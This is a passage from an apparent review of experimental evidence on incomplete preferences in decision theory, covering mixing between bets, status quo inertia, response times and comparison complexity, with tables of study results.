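| 35% | 35% | 32% | 37.2% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 40% |
| 45% | 45% | 32% | 42.8% |

This student can rank every option but strictly prefers the mixture at 30% and 35%, and may also choose it at 40%. Repeatedly claiming indifference is therefore not enough to show that someone's preferences are incomplete.

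### What a price of zero means

In a further experiment, Cettolin and Riedl measured what participants would pay to mix, and treated a price of zero as a sign of incompleteness. As the table shows, a person with complete preferences who mixes in several rows must strictly prefer the mixture in at least some of them, and should pay a little to keep it. An undecided person may mix to avoid choosing, even if they think the mixture is no better than the urns, so they have no reason to pay.

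Other researchers read prices the opposite way. Danan and Ziegelmeyer counted a choice as unresolved when people gave up a bonus to postpone it, and Qiu and Ong took a high price for randomizing as a sign of inner conflict. Each inference needs a different assumption:

| Observation | Inference | Assumption | Who could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixes repeatedly but won't pay | Incomplete preferences | Anyone with complete preferences who mixes repeatedly would pay the smallest fee | A hedger who gains very little |
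| Pays to mix | Incomplete preferences | Only undecided people find mixing better than choosing | A hedger |
| Pays to mix | Complete hedging preference | Undecided people never find mixing better than choosing | An undecided person who dislikes choosing or follows a cautious rule |

When the odds are unknown, many people may want to hedge, so paying to mix is weak evidence of incompleteness. Refusing to pay is better evidence, but only if the fee is small. At a known chance of 35%, the student in the example gains 2.2 percentage points from mixing, worth about 33 cents with a €15 prize. This student would refuse to pay a fee of 50 cents and so would look undecided. People who claimed indifference by mistake would also refuse to pay.

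Cettolin and Riedl found that about half of their participants violated the standard models. Of these, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, and about a third as if they liked to randomize. The behaviour of the rest fitted both explanations. Roughly a quarter of all participants therefore seem to have been undecided rather than hedging.

### Giving an interval for each bet

Halevy and colleagues tested for incompleteness without putting a price on mixing. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students at the University of Toronto saw two shapes. For each shape, they stated what chance of winning a lottery would make the lottery equivalent to a bet on that shape, giving either a single value or an interval. They then chose one of the two bets or set the odds for a mixture of them.

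One question from one round determined whether a student won 30 Canadian dollars. If it was one of the first two, the computer drew a lottery with a random chance of winning, r, and applied these rules:

- If r was above the student's interval, the student received the lottery.
- If r was below the interval, the student received the bet on the shape.
- If r was inside the interval, the student had an even chance of receiving the lottery or the bet.

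A student who maximizes expected utility and thinks the left shape has a 60% chance of being larger wants the bet when r is below 60% and the lottery when r is above it. Mixing the two would not help, so the student should enter exactly 60% for the left shape and 40% for the right. These add up to 100% because one shape must be larger. In the third question, this student should put everything on the left. Only a student who enters 50% for both shapes has no reason to avoid mixing.

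A maxmin bettor also enters single values, because mixing a bet with a known lottery is not a hedge under that model. However, the values can add up to less than 100%. The bettor in the earlier example would enter 40% for each shape.

Halevy and colleagues wanted to test completeness with as few other assumptions as possible. They used these:

- **Winning is preferred.** A higher known chance of the prize is better than a lower one.
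- **Statewise transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, anything with a higher chance of winning than A whichever shape is larger is strictly better than B. Likewise, A is strictly better than anything with a lower chance than B in both cases.
- **Convexity.** If two options are at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of them.
- **Weak certainty independence.** If two options are each part of a mixture with the same known lottery, replacing that lottery with another in both mixtures does not change which mixture is better.

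The paper's "convex preferences" satisfy completeness and the first three conditions. Its "multiple prior preferences" also satisfy the fourth, and include maxmin and several more flexible models of choice when the odds are unknown.

### Why some intervals contradict complete preferences

Suppose a student enters 45% to 55% for both bets and mixes evenly between them in the third question. A hedger could well choose that even mixture, but no one with convex preferences could give those two intervals:

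1. The left interval reaches 55%, so the student accepts an even mixture of the left bet and a 55% lottery instead of taking the lottery itself. If the student's preferences are complete, this mixture must be at least as good as a 55% chance of winning.
2. The same holds for an even mixture of the right bet and a 55% lottery.
3. By convexity, an even mixture of those two mixtures is also at least as good as a 55% chance.
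4. This combined mixture gives the student a quarter of each bet and half of the lottery. An even mixture of the two bets wins 50% of the time whichever shape is larger, so the overall chance is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 55% = 52.5%.
5. A 52.5% chance would then be at least as good as a 55% chance of the same prize, which is impossible if the student prefers to win.

The first step depends on completeness. An undecided student can accept the mixture without judging it to be at least as good as the lottery, so the contradiction does not arise.

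More generally, if u_L and u_R are the upper ends of the two intervals, convex preferences require

½ × ( (u_L + u_R)/2 + ½ ) ≥ min(u_L, u_R).

If the upper ends are equal, neither can be above 50%. Multiple prior preferences must meet a stricter limit, u_L + u_R ≤ 1. Someone who used the harmonic mean and thought each shape had either a 20% or an 80% chance of being larger would enter about 26% to 40% for both. Caution lowers the value of both bets, so such a hedger's intervals lie below 50%, while an undecided student's intervals may extend well above it.

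Convex preferences also imply that a student who bets everything on one shape in the third question gave that shape an interval that starts at 50% or higher, and that a student who puts at most 75% on a shape gave it an interval that starts at 50% or lower.

### How often students broke the rules

The table shows the share of all rounds that fits each class of preferences. Halevy and colleagues accounted for the sliders moving in whole percentage points.

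| Answers to the first two questions | All rounds | Expected utility | Multiple prior | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two single values | 59.3% | 52.9% | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| At least one interval | 40.7% | 0% | 3.9% | 23.2% |
| Total | 100% | 52.9% | 59.4% | 79.3% |

In about 21% of rounds, the answers fit no complete convex preference. When students gave at least one interval, their answers were inconsistent with convex preferences 43% of the time and with multiple prior preferences 90% of the time.

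Violations were spread across many students. While 12% of students fitted expected utility in every round, 73% violated convex preferences at least once, 42% in at least three rounds and 19% in at least five. The corresponding shares violating multiple prior preferences were 84%, 66% and 55%.

Students mixed the two bets in 63% of rounds. Halevy and colleagues attribute 32% of these mixtures to indifference, because the students had entered exactly 50% for both shapes. They attribute another 38% to hedging and the remaining 30% to incompleteness. They consider the 30% a lower bound, since an undecided student can also give answers that fit complete preferences.

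The share of mixtures attributed to incompleteness is a lower bound only if mistakes are rare. Three of the 12 rounds had an obvious correct answer, and 104 of the 218 students got at least one of them wrong. Among the other 114 students, the share was still 26%, so confusion does not account for most of it.

But students more often broke the rule linking the intervals to the third question. A student might, for example, value the left bet at 60% to 90% and still put half of the mixture on the right. In rounds with an interval, 29% of answers broke this rule, while 18% broke the rule about upper ends, as in the earlier example. Among the 114 students who passed all three easy rounds, the figures were 33% and 8%.

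Bewley's model doesn't predict this behaviour either. In the version Halevy and colleagues use, students mix if they cannot rank the bets. They would put everything on the left if its whole interval were above 50%, and would mix only if the interval contained 50%, so they would never break the linking rule. The students who did break it may have been undecided and chosen in some other way, or they may have answered the three questions inconsistently.

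Other results support Bewley's model. Under this model, if a student's interval for one shape runs from a to b, the interval for the other should run from 1 − b to 1 − a, so the four ends should average 50%. In 51% of rounds with an interval, the average was between 49% and 51%. Multiple prior preferences fit the data much worse. Under them, the two upper ends should add up to at most 100%, but they added up to 126% on average.

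However, students would have produced the same symmetry if they had ignored the payment rules and used the sliders to report a range of probabilities. They had little reason not to, because giving an interval of average width on one question lowered their expected winnings by less than a cent. The average interval was about 27 points wide. Replacing it with its midpoint would have raised a student's expected winnings by about 27 cents if that question counted for payment, but only one question counted.

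Halevy and colleagues also compared a pair of squares with a pair of rectangles that had almost the same areas. Students bet on the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. For the squares, half of the students entered 50% for both bets and 32% gave an interval, compared with 18% and 54% for the rectangles. Violations of convex preferences rose from 19% for the squares to 28% for the rectangles. Comparing squares takes only one side length, while comparing rectangles means weighing height against width, so students seem to have used intervals when they found the comparison difficult but did not regard it as a tie.

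Regret is another possible reason to mix. Under the minimax regret rule, people choose the option that minimizes how much worse off they could end up than if they had chosen differently. This rule can produce intervals, but 73% of the intervals students gave violated its limits. The idea that making a definite choice carries a fixed mental burden does not fit the data well either, because the same students often gave single values in some rounds and wide intervals in others.

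Random variation in choice may be a more serious rival explanation. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate several explanations for why people mix. Stochastic choice was the main explanation, while convex risk preferences and incomplete preferences accounted for only a small proportion of observations.

### Imprecise beliefs, not conflicting tastes

The test also assumes that preferences are convex, so someone who dislikes mixtures could violate its rules and still rank every option. Dominiak and Schnedler found that a non-negligible number of people who dislike unknown odds also seem to dislike randomizing. A dislike of mixing is unlikely to explain most of the violations in the shape experiment, since students mixed the two bets in 91% of the rounds where they gave an interval.

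A bigger limitation is that the shape experiment could detect only what *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls "indecisiveness in beliefs". It could not detect conflicting tastes, which Nielsen and Rigotti considered the more important source of incompleteness in their own experiment.

The same method would not work for a choice between careers. The contradiction arises because the two bets together guarantee a 50% chance of the prize, whatever the student believes about the shapes. A coin toss between law and philosophy has no such known value, so an experimenter could not show that someone had valued the two careers inconsistently. Halevy and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the method to choices over time and choices that affect other people.

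## Keeping what one has as a sign of incompleteness

People who cannot rank two options may keep whichever one they already have. Bewley added this behaviour to his model with an extra assumption called inertia. In *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences* (Bewley, 2011), a decision maker with a set of probability distributions gives up the status quo only if the change raises the expected payoff under every distribution in the set.

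According to *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000), Bewley added the assumption because people with incomplete preferences can otherwise make a series of inconsistent decisions, like the job seeker whose swaps led to a lower salary. But incompleteness does not imply inertia. An undecided person might toss a coin or pay to wait instead, so people who swap freely may still have preferential gaps.

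### Buying and selling the same bet

Suppose a bet pays $10 if some event happens. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount thinks the chance could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, so to them the bet is worth between $4 and $6. If they own the bet, they will sell it for no less than $6, because any lower price is a bad deal if the chance is 0.6. If they own cash, they will pay at most $4 for the bet, because any higher price is a bad deal if the chance is 0.4.

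| Sure amount | Starts with the bet | Starts with the cash |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | Keeps the bet | Swaps for the bet |
| $5 | Keeps the bet | Keeps the cash |
| $7 | Swaps for the cash | Keeps the cash |

When the cash amount is between $4 and $6, this person keeps whichever option they started with, even if offered a small bonus to swap. If the cash is $5 and the bonus is 10 cents, swapping the bet for the cash would give them $5.10 for something that could be worth $6. If they started with the cash, they would be paying $4.90, after the bonus, for a bet that could be worth only $4. They would need a bonus of more than $1 to swap in either direction. Someone who is sure that the chance of winning is 50% is indifferent at $5 and would swap either way for a cent.

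By contrast, a maxmin bettor, who judges each option by its worst expected result, values the bet at $4 whether or not they own it, so they would sell it for $5. *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* (Ortoleva, 2008) describes an experiment by Roca and colleagues in which people tended to keep a gamble with unknown odds rather than swap it for one with known odds. This counts against ordinary maxmin preferences. However, a bettor who applied the maxmin rule to the swap itself, and accepted it only if its worst expected gain was positive, would follow Bewley's rule exactly. Inertia may therefore reflect caution about change rather than a gap in preferences.

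### Choice models with a status quo

Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, extend the idea to options of any kind. In their model, a person has several utility functions and an overall score that combines them. Without a status quo, the person picks the option with the highest score. With a status quo, they consider only the options that beat it on every utility function. They pick the highest-scoring of these, or keep the status quo if there are none.

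Suppose the job seeker scores each job by averaging their two weightings. Job B then scores 50, and job A with a salary of 85 scores 52.5. A job seeker with neither job would take A. One who already had B would keep it until A's salary reached 110, where A clearly becomes the better job.

Ortoleva develops a similar model for unknown odds, but works in the opposite direction from Bewley. He starts with a complete ranking for each possible status quo and assumes that these rankings favour the status quo. From this he derives that the person acts as if they required an improvement under every probability in a set before giving up the status quo. So the same choices can come from one incomplete preference or from a complete one that changes with the status quo.

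The later paper *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) models status quo bias with a single utility function. In this model, the status quo puts some options psychologically out of reach, and the person picks the best of the rest. Status quo bias alone therefore can't show that someone's preferences are incomplete. Evidence of incompleteness has to come from when people keep what they have and how much it takes to get them to switch.

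### Inherited portfolios and office moves

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave the bias its name in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They had 486 students, mostly in the first year of an MBA, answer hypothetical questions in several versions. In one question, students had inherited money and chose between shares in a moderate-risk and a high-risk company. When the inheritance was in cash, 40% chose the high-risk company. That figure was 56% when the money was already in the high-risk company and 37% when it was already in the moderate-risk company.

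Across all the questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarise the effect with two equations. N is the percentage of people who choose an option when there is no status quo:

chosen when it is the status quo = 17 + 0.83 × N

chosen when something else is the status quo = 0.83 × N

Two equally popular options would therefore split 59 to 41 in favour of the status quo. We would expect the same results if 17% of students always kept what they had and the other 83% ignored the status quo. The 17% may have been unable to rank the options, or they may have answered carelessly. In the status quo versions, the current option always came first on the list, so some students may have chosen it because of its position.

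Another question resembles the bet with two prices. Students imagined running a consulting firm that could move between an older building and a newer, more convenient one. Those who started in the older building would pay an average of about 10% of the new rent extra to move. Those who started in the newer building wanted their rent to fall by about 22% before they would move to the older one. The two figures would have been about the same if students had valued the convenience equally in both directions. Because different students answered the two versions, the gap is a difference between groups and does not give a range for any individual.

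### Paying people to swap

Santiago Sautua tested Bewley's prediction with real money in two experiments. In the later one, reported in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Diversification* (Sautua, 2016), 51 participants picked five digits and one of two identical ten-sided dice. They learned only afterwards that they would win $10 if their die landed on one of their digits. Another 49 picked a colour and one of two bags, each of which would hold ten red and blue balls in unknown proportions. They would win $10 if a ball from their bag matched their colour. Everyone could then switch to the other die or bag for a bonus of 10 cents.

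In the earlier experiment, Sautua (2017, *Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making?*) also offered a small bonus but assigned the original die or bag at random.

| How participants got their die or bag | Stayed, known odds | Stayed, unknown odds |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 31% | 49% |
| Own choice | 47% | 61% |

Unknown odds increased staying by 18 points in one experiment and 14 in the other, as Bewley's model predicts. The evidence is not strong, since the second difference has a p-value of 0.078 on a one-sided test, or about 0.16 on a two-sided one. Bewley's prediction also depends on how participants thought about the bags. An assistant drew the number of red balls at random from 0 to 10, so anyone who averaged over the possible draws would know that each bag had a 50% chance of winning and would have no more reason to stay than the people with dice.

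The results for known odds are harder to explain. Two fair dice with the same winning digits are equally good, so neither imprecise beliefs nor conflicting tastes can make them incomparable. Yet nearly half of the participants who had chosen their own die turned down the bonus. Some may not have cared about 10 cents, and if everyone had ignored the bonus and ticked a box at random, about half would have stayed. A larger bonus would help distinguish incomplete preferences from indifference to small change. People who ignore 10 cents should take the larger bonus, while someone who thinks that each bag has a 40% to 60% chance of winning would need more than $2 to switch.

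Sautua attributes much of this inertia to regret. People who switch and then lose may blame themselves because staying would have been better. In the 2017 article, Sautua concludes that regret and indecision about unknown odds are equally important causes of inertia. Regret could also explain why more people stayed when they had picked the die or bag themselves, since they may feel more responsible for abandoning their own choice. Incomplete preferences don't explain this difference, because the options were the same in both experiments.

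Participants in the later experiment could then spread their bet across both dice or both bags, with a $5 prize on each and no bonus. Of the 30 people who had kept their original bag, 20 did so. Sautua notes that no major theory of choice predicts this. In Bewley's model, a person who cares only about average winnings would keep the original bag, because it could have the better odds.

A strong dislike of risk could reconcile the two decisions. If each bag's chance of winning is between 0.4 and 0.6, someone who gets more than 69% as much utility from $5 as from $10 is better off spreading the bet, whatever the two chances are within that range. Most people who turned down a bonus for switching bags were willing to change their bet in another way without a bonus, so they were not following a simple rule of leaving things as they were.

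### Comparing choices before and after ownership

Sautua's experiments did not show what people would choose if they owned neither gamble. Maltz and Romagnoli (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, had 143 students make the same choices twice. The students first chose between a gamble on one bag of chips, which paid $10 for a white chip and $4 for a black one, and each of 15 gambles on another bag. They then received the gamble on the first bag and said whether they would swap it for each of the others. A bag with known odds held 50 chips of each colour. The contents of an unknown bag depended on the last two digits of a stock index at the end of the session.

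| Gamble they owned | Alternatives | Students | Increase in keeping the owned gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known odds | Known odds | 33 | 4 points (p = 0.27) |
| Known odds | Unknown odds | 43 | 12 points (p < 0.001) |
| Unknown odds | Known odds | 31 | 10 points (p = 0.008) |
| Unknown odds | Unknown odds | 36 | 1 point (p = 0.69) |

In the two mixed treatments, students needed 5% to 6% more in expected payoff to give up the gamble they owned. Bewley's model correctly predicts this bias, and it correctly predicts no bias when all the odds are known. But it fails when all the odds are unknown, because students showed no bias there either. Maltz and Romagnoli show that, under the model, if a person's set of probabilities is symmetric around even odds, someone who keeps a known gamble over an unknown one should also keep one unknown gamble over another.

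The last treatment seems to contradict Sautua, who found more inertia with two unknown bags than with two known dice. Maltz and Romagnoli may have missed a small effect, because the alternatives they offered improved in steps of 50 cents, which makes it hard to detect a reluctance worth only 10 or 20 cents. But a student with a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for each bag would need an extra $1.20 to swap the $10 or $4 gamble for the same gamble on the other bag. If many students had ranges that wide and followed Bewley's rule, the experiment should have detected their reluctance to swap.

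Maltz and Romagnoli suggest that incompleteness comes from dissimilarity between the options rather than from unknown odds. This fits the common finding that unlike options, such as different careers, are hard to rank, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The difference between the mixed and matched treatments is also less certain than it appears in the table. Working back from the p-values for each treatment gives roughly p = 0.04 for the difference.

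### What else could keep people where they are

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, can produce the same pattern as the bet with two prices. Suppose the chance of winning $10 is known to be 50%, and a person counts losses double. If they have $5 and could buy the bet, they could gain or lose $5, so they refuse. If they own the bet and could sell it for $5, they face the same possible gain and loss, and refuse again. In Bewley's model there is no inertia here, because the odds are known. Keeping what one has when the odds are known therefore points to loss aversion, provided the options don't also involve conflicting tastes.

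The evidence on this test is mixed. Many of Sautua's participants stayed with known odds, as loss aversion over possible regret would predict. But Maltz and Romagnoli calculate that when all the odds were known, ordinary loss aversion of the strength estimated in earlier research should have changed about 1.5 of each student's 15 choices in favour of the owned gamble. The average net change was only 0.39 choices.

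Switching can also take effort or money. *Costly switching from a status quo* (2018) models people as choosing the option with the highest utility after subtracting the cost of switching. If this cost is fixed, a person needs the same extra benefit for every swap, however similar or different the options are, whereas a person with incomplete preferences should need more when the options are harder to compare. Switching costs probably mattered little in Sautua's later experiment, because participants ticked a box on the same form whether they stayed or switched.

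People may also repeat past choices to avoid thinking about them again. In *Deeper Habits*, Khaw and Zorrilla (2018) had participants repeatedly decide whether to buy or decline individual assets. Switching was free and all the relevant information was always available, but past choices still influenced participants. Khaw and Zorrilla rule out models of habit formation and propose that people save mental effort by reconsidering only occasionally. If so, prompting people to compare the options again should get them to switch, whereas people who have already compared the options and still cannot rank them should stay with what they have.

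A default can also look like advice. In *On Deciding When to Decide*, Gilboa and Wang (2017) point out that an employee who knows little about pensions might sensibly assume that most people choose the default contribution. Students who imagined inheriting a portfolio could likewise have thought their great-uncle had picked it for a reason. Assigning the status quo by a visible lottery removes this information, so any remaining bias must have another cause. In Sautua's 2017 experiment, 49% of people who didn't know the odds kept what they had, even though it had been assigned at random.

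Sweetening the owned gamble could help separate several of these explanations. Suppose someone owns gamble A and refuses to swap it for B, even with a 10-cent bonus. The experimenter then offers A+, the same gamble on the same bag with 10 cents added to both prizes. A person who cannot rank A and B should accept A+, because it is better whatever the odds. Someone who kept A because swapping takes effort worth more than 10 cents, or because they were not paying attention, should refuse A+ as well. A loss-averse person would also accept A+, since the swap involves no possible loss. To separate loss aversion from incompleteness, the experimenter would have to repeat the test with known odds. Maltz and Romagnoli always put the alternatives on a different bag from the owned gamble, so their results don't include this comparison.

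## Response times, confidence and changing answers

People who struggle with a decision often take longer over it, feel less sure of it and give a different answer when asked again. Someone with a complete ranking would behave the same way if the options were nearly equal and comparing them took some effort, so this behaviour alone doesn't show that a person's preferences are incomplete.

### Why near ties are slow

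Psychologists often model a choice as evidence accumulation, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. The standard version is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. A choice between A and B works as follows:

1. A running total starts at zero, halfway between a threshold for choosing A at +a and a threshold for choosing B at −a.
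2. At each moment, the person adds a new impression of which option is better. These impressions vary randomly, but on average they move the total towards the better option at a speed μ, called the drift.
3. The drift is larger when the options are further apart in value, and zero when they are equal.
4. The person chooses as soon as the total reaches either threshold.

If σ measures the noise, then

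P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2μa/σ²)),

and the average decision time is (a/μ) × tanh(μa/σ²), or a²/σ² when the drift is zero. The table sets a and σ to 1.

| Drift towards A | Chooses A | Average time | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 39% |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 21% |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 4% |

People with complete preferences should therefore be slowest and least consistent when the options are almost equal. These choices matter least, but they should need the most time because it takes longer to discover that two options are equal than to recognise that one is clearly better.

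The job seeker with two weightings would be slow too. If they think about salary one moment and leisure the next, the evidence for jobs A and B will tend to cancel out, and the total will fluctuate much as it does in a tie. So a slow or changeable answer does not show that someone's preferences are incomplete. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants, for example, took only slightly longer to say "I don't know" than to call two gambles equal.

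### Recovering preferences from response times

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, tested how much response times reveal about choices involving risk, delayed payments and sharing money. They used each person's choices to estimate a single number, such as how heavily the person weighs losses, and from it worked out which questions should be near ties for that person. In every dataset, people took longest on those questions.

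In one experiment, all 61 participants first chose whether to accept or reject a gamble with an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Someone who weighs losses 1.6 times as heavily as gains would be indifferent. Of the 44 who rejected the gamble, those who took longer tended to be less averse to losses across all 30 of their choices (rank correlation 0.43). The response time for a single choice therefore helped to rank people by loss aversion, even though they had all given the same answer.

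Konovalov and Krajbich also estimated preferences from response times alone. They took the slowest tenth of each person's responses, calculated the preference that would make the person indifferent between the options in each of those questions, and averaged the results. These estimates correlated with estimates from choices at 0.44 to 0.71. The method uses slow responses because they occur almost only near indifference, whereas quick ones can occur at any strength of preference.

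People were also more likely to reverse slow choices. When they saw the same risky choice twice, the median time for a first answer was 2.36 seconds if they later reversed it and 1.40 seconds if they repeated it. For choices about delayed payments, the times were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds. The relationship held after adjusting for the estimated difference in value between the options. This could mean that some pairs are hard to rank for reasons other than closeness in value, but Konovalov and Krajbich point out that the same question can be harder on one attempt than on another, and that their estimates of difficulty are approximate.

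These decisions took only a few seconds, so the results may not apply to a choice between careers, where a long delay could reflect careful thought. Complexity, stakes and practice also affect response times. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) uses response times to help train AI systems on human choices, but describes these times as an often noisy and confounded guide to the strength of a preference.

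### Inferring a preference from noisy choices

Choosing A more often than B does not prove that a person gets more utility from A on average. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018; published version 2021) gives the example of a person choosing between a lottery with a 5% chance of paying 20 and a sure payment of 1. The person's attitude to risk varies, and they choose the sure payment 60% of the time. But when they favour the lottery, they sometimes favour it strongly, so its average utility is slightly higher. To infer a preference from choice rates alone, an analyst must assume something about the noise, such as that it is symmetric.

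Response times can replace this assumption if larger differences in utility always lead to faster answers. Let p be the share of choices that go to A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of A choices and B choices that the person makes within time t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A has at least as much average utility as B if

F_B(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × F_A(t) for every t.

The analyst can infer a preference for A if, within every possible time limit, the person has chosen A at least as often as B. Suppose someone chooses A 60 times and B 40 times, but 20 of the B choices and only five of the A choices take less than two seconds. The condition fails because B is ahead at the two-second limit. The quick B choices suggest that the person sometimes favours B strongly, so B could have the higher average utility.

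The proof assumes that each person has a single underlying utility function, so the method cannot detect incomplete preferences and may hide them. Suppose the job seeker uses each of the two weightings half the time, and answers faster when the jobs are further apart on the weighting in use. Job A scores 12 points higher than the other job on one weighting and 12 points lower on the other, so both answers are equally common and equally fast, and the method finds indifference. After a raise to 85, job A scores 15 points higher or 10 points lower. The job seeker still chooses it only half the time, but chooses it faster than the other job. The method then finds a strict preference for A, because it in effect averages two weightings that the job seeker has no settled way of combining.

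### Confidence and ranges of values

Another approach is to ask people how sure they are. According to Halevy and colleagues, Butler and Loomes (2007) had people give ranges for the sums of money and the probabilities of winning that they considered equivalent to each of two lotteries, and compared these ranges with repeated choices between the same lotteries. The ranges were not incentivized, meaning that they did not affect what participants earned, and neither were the "not sure" ranges in the study by Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer.

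Enke and Graeber (2023) studied "cognitive uncertainty", people's uncertainty about their own valuations. In their model, a person who is unsure mixes their own assessment with a default value. For example, someone who gives a weight of 80% to the stated chance of winning and 20% to a default of 50% will treat a 5% chance as 14% and a 95% chance as 86%, so they will overvalue long shots and undervalue near certainties. But they still have a single value for every lottery, so their preferences can be complete even if they have little confidence in them. Enke and Graeber's measure of confidence was not incentivized.

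By contrast, the intervals that students gave in the shape experiment by Halevy and colleagues did affect their pay, but only slightly. Students tended to spend more time in rounds where they gave an interval. Halevy and colleagues take this as a sign that students chose intervals deliberately, and it makes carelessness a less likely explanation. However, the drift-diffusion model also predicts longer times when two shapes are hard to tell apart.

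Low confidence is not a reliable sign of a mistake. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of identifying risky choices that people could improve: self-rated confidence, tests for specific misconceptions, and tests of whether the same pattern appears in a related task where it is objectively wrong. The three methods disagreed about which choices these were.

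### Closeness and difficulty

Two options can be hard to compare without being close in value. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, illustrate this with three phone plans:

| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| First | $10.95 | $4.45 |
| Second | $11.00 | $3.45 |
| Third | $32.00 | $1.60 |

The second plan is cheaper than the first for almost anyone who uses data. The third is cheaper than the first only above about 7.4 gigabytes a month, so comparing those two takes more work.

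In Shubatt and Yang's model, a comparison becomes easier as the ratio

(difference in value) / (dissimilarity of the options)

increases. It is easiest when one option is at least as good on every feature. Suppose a job seeker has settled on equal weights for salary and leisure, so that jobs A and B tie at 50 points each. A raise of 5 makes A better by 2.5 points. If we measure dissimilarity by adding up the weighted differences in salary and leisure, the improved job differs from the original A by 2.5 and from B by 62.5. The ratio is 1 in the first comparison and 0.04 in the second. This person will easily see that the raise improves A, but may still struggle to choose between the improved A and B.

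Complex trade-offs can make a complete ranking look incomplete on the small-improvement test, as can feelings about law that change from day to day. If a choice stays difficult after one option is slightly improved, that is therefore evidence against a near tie between options that are easy to compare, but it doesn't show that the preferences are incomplete.

Shubatt and Yang tested their measure on large sets of choices between goods with several features, between lotteries and between delayed payments. People were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict an earlier answer when the trade-offs were most complex than when they were least complex. They also answered more slowly and were less certain. How close people were to indifference could not fully explain these patterns.

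For the goods with several features, the researchers assigned the values, so one option was objectively worth more. Participants had no conflicting tastes to resolve, yet complex trade-offs still made their choices less consistent. If choices get harder as the trade-offs grow while the difference in value stays fixed, the cause may simply be that the options are hard to evaluate. An experimenter could compare these choices with similar ones in which people supply their own values. Any additional inconsistency in the second set would be better evidence of unsettled tastes, although day-to-day changes in mood could also produce it.

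The model also offers an alternative explanation for preference reversals, which Cailloux and Destercke count as evidence of incompleteness. People often choose one lottery but put a higher price on the other. When Shubatt and Yang had people value the lotteries in chances of winning instead of money, the reversals disappeared at the group level. The same happened with delayed payments when people valued them in units of time. This fits the idea that people have stable values but make errors that depend on how the experimenter asks.

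Increasing the sweetener gradually might help to separate difficulty from incompleteness, although a gradual rise in how often people choose the improved option would not rule out incompleteness. In Shubatt and Yang's model, each increase in the sweetener makes people somewhat more likely to choose that option. A job seeker with two weightings who tosses a coin whenever the two favour different jobs would instead choose A half the time until its salary reached 110, and then always choose it. But if the weight on salary could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and a different value came to mind each time, the job seeker would choose A 60% of the time at a salary of 85, and the rate would rise steadily to 100% at 110.

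### What choice frequencies can rule out

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, ask when changing answers could come from indifference alone. If they do, every option that a person sometimes chooses from a menu must be tied for best on that menu. This implies two conditions:

- If the person sometimes chooses an option from a large menu, they must sometimes choose it from any smaller menu that contains it.
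- If the person sometimes chooses A over B, and sometimes chooses B from a larger menu that includes A, they must sometimes choose A from that menu too.

The pattern that Eliaz and Ok attribute to indecision violates the second condition. The person sometimes chooses A over B, but when A+ is also available they choose only A+ or B, so indifference cannot fully explain these choices.

These conditions only distinguish between "never" and "sometimes", which makes them hard to apply to noisy data. Someone who chooses A over B 99% of the time could count as indifferent, even though they more likely prefer A and occasionally choose B by mistake. And if people sometimes choose each option on every menu, indifference can explain any set of choice frequencies. Even one accidental choice of A over A+ would weaken the evidence in the previous example.

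Ok and Tserenjigmid also consider people who know what they like best but occasionally try something else. They show that this experimentation is compatible with a standard random utility model, which adds independent noise from the same distribution to each option's utility. The model is also compatible with choosing at random among options that the person does not strictly rank. Data that fit a random utility model could therefore come from noise, experimentation or incomplete preferences.

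### The indifference hypothesis

Someone who chooses A on one occasion and B on another might just be indifferent between them. *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025; later retitled *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis*) tested how much changing behaviour indifference could explain. In Britain and Germany, 308 people saw 15 menus of lotteries five times each, without feedback. They could defer any choice, but deferring cost them 50 pence or cents if that choice counted for payment.

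For each person, Dohmen and Gerasimou combined the five answers to each menu, treating every lottery the person chose at least once as tied for best. They then checked whether a single ranking, with ties allowed, could explain all the combined answers.

| Combined answers | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a ranking without ties | 34 | 11% |
| Fit a ranking only if it includes ties | 46 | 15% |
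| Fit no complete ranking | 228 | 74% |

Indifference therefore accounts for the behaviour of 46 of the 274 people who did not fit a strict ranking, or about 17%. This is a share of people, not of unstable choices. Some of the other 228 may also have switched between lotteries they considered equal but failed the test because of mistakes elsewhere, and one error in 75 decisions can be enough to fail.

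Random preferences, rather than indifference, might explain the choices of some people who passed. Of the 80 people who fit a complete ranking, 65 also satisfied two basic conditions of random utility. Dohmen and Gerasimou used response times to choose between the two explanations for each person, and classified the 40 who took less than 10.67 seconds on average as more likely to have fixed preferences with ties. This cutoff was the median among the other 15 of the 80, so the classification is only a rough guide. It also treats slower people as more likely to have random preferences, although they may just read or calculate more slowly.

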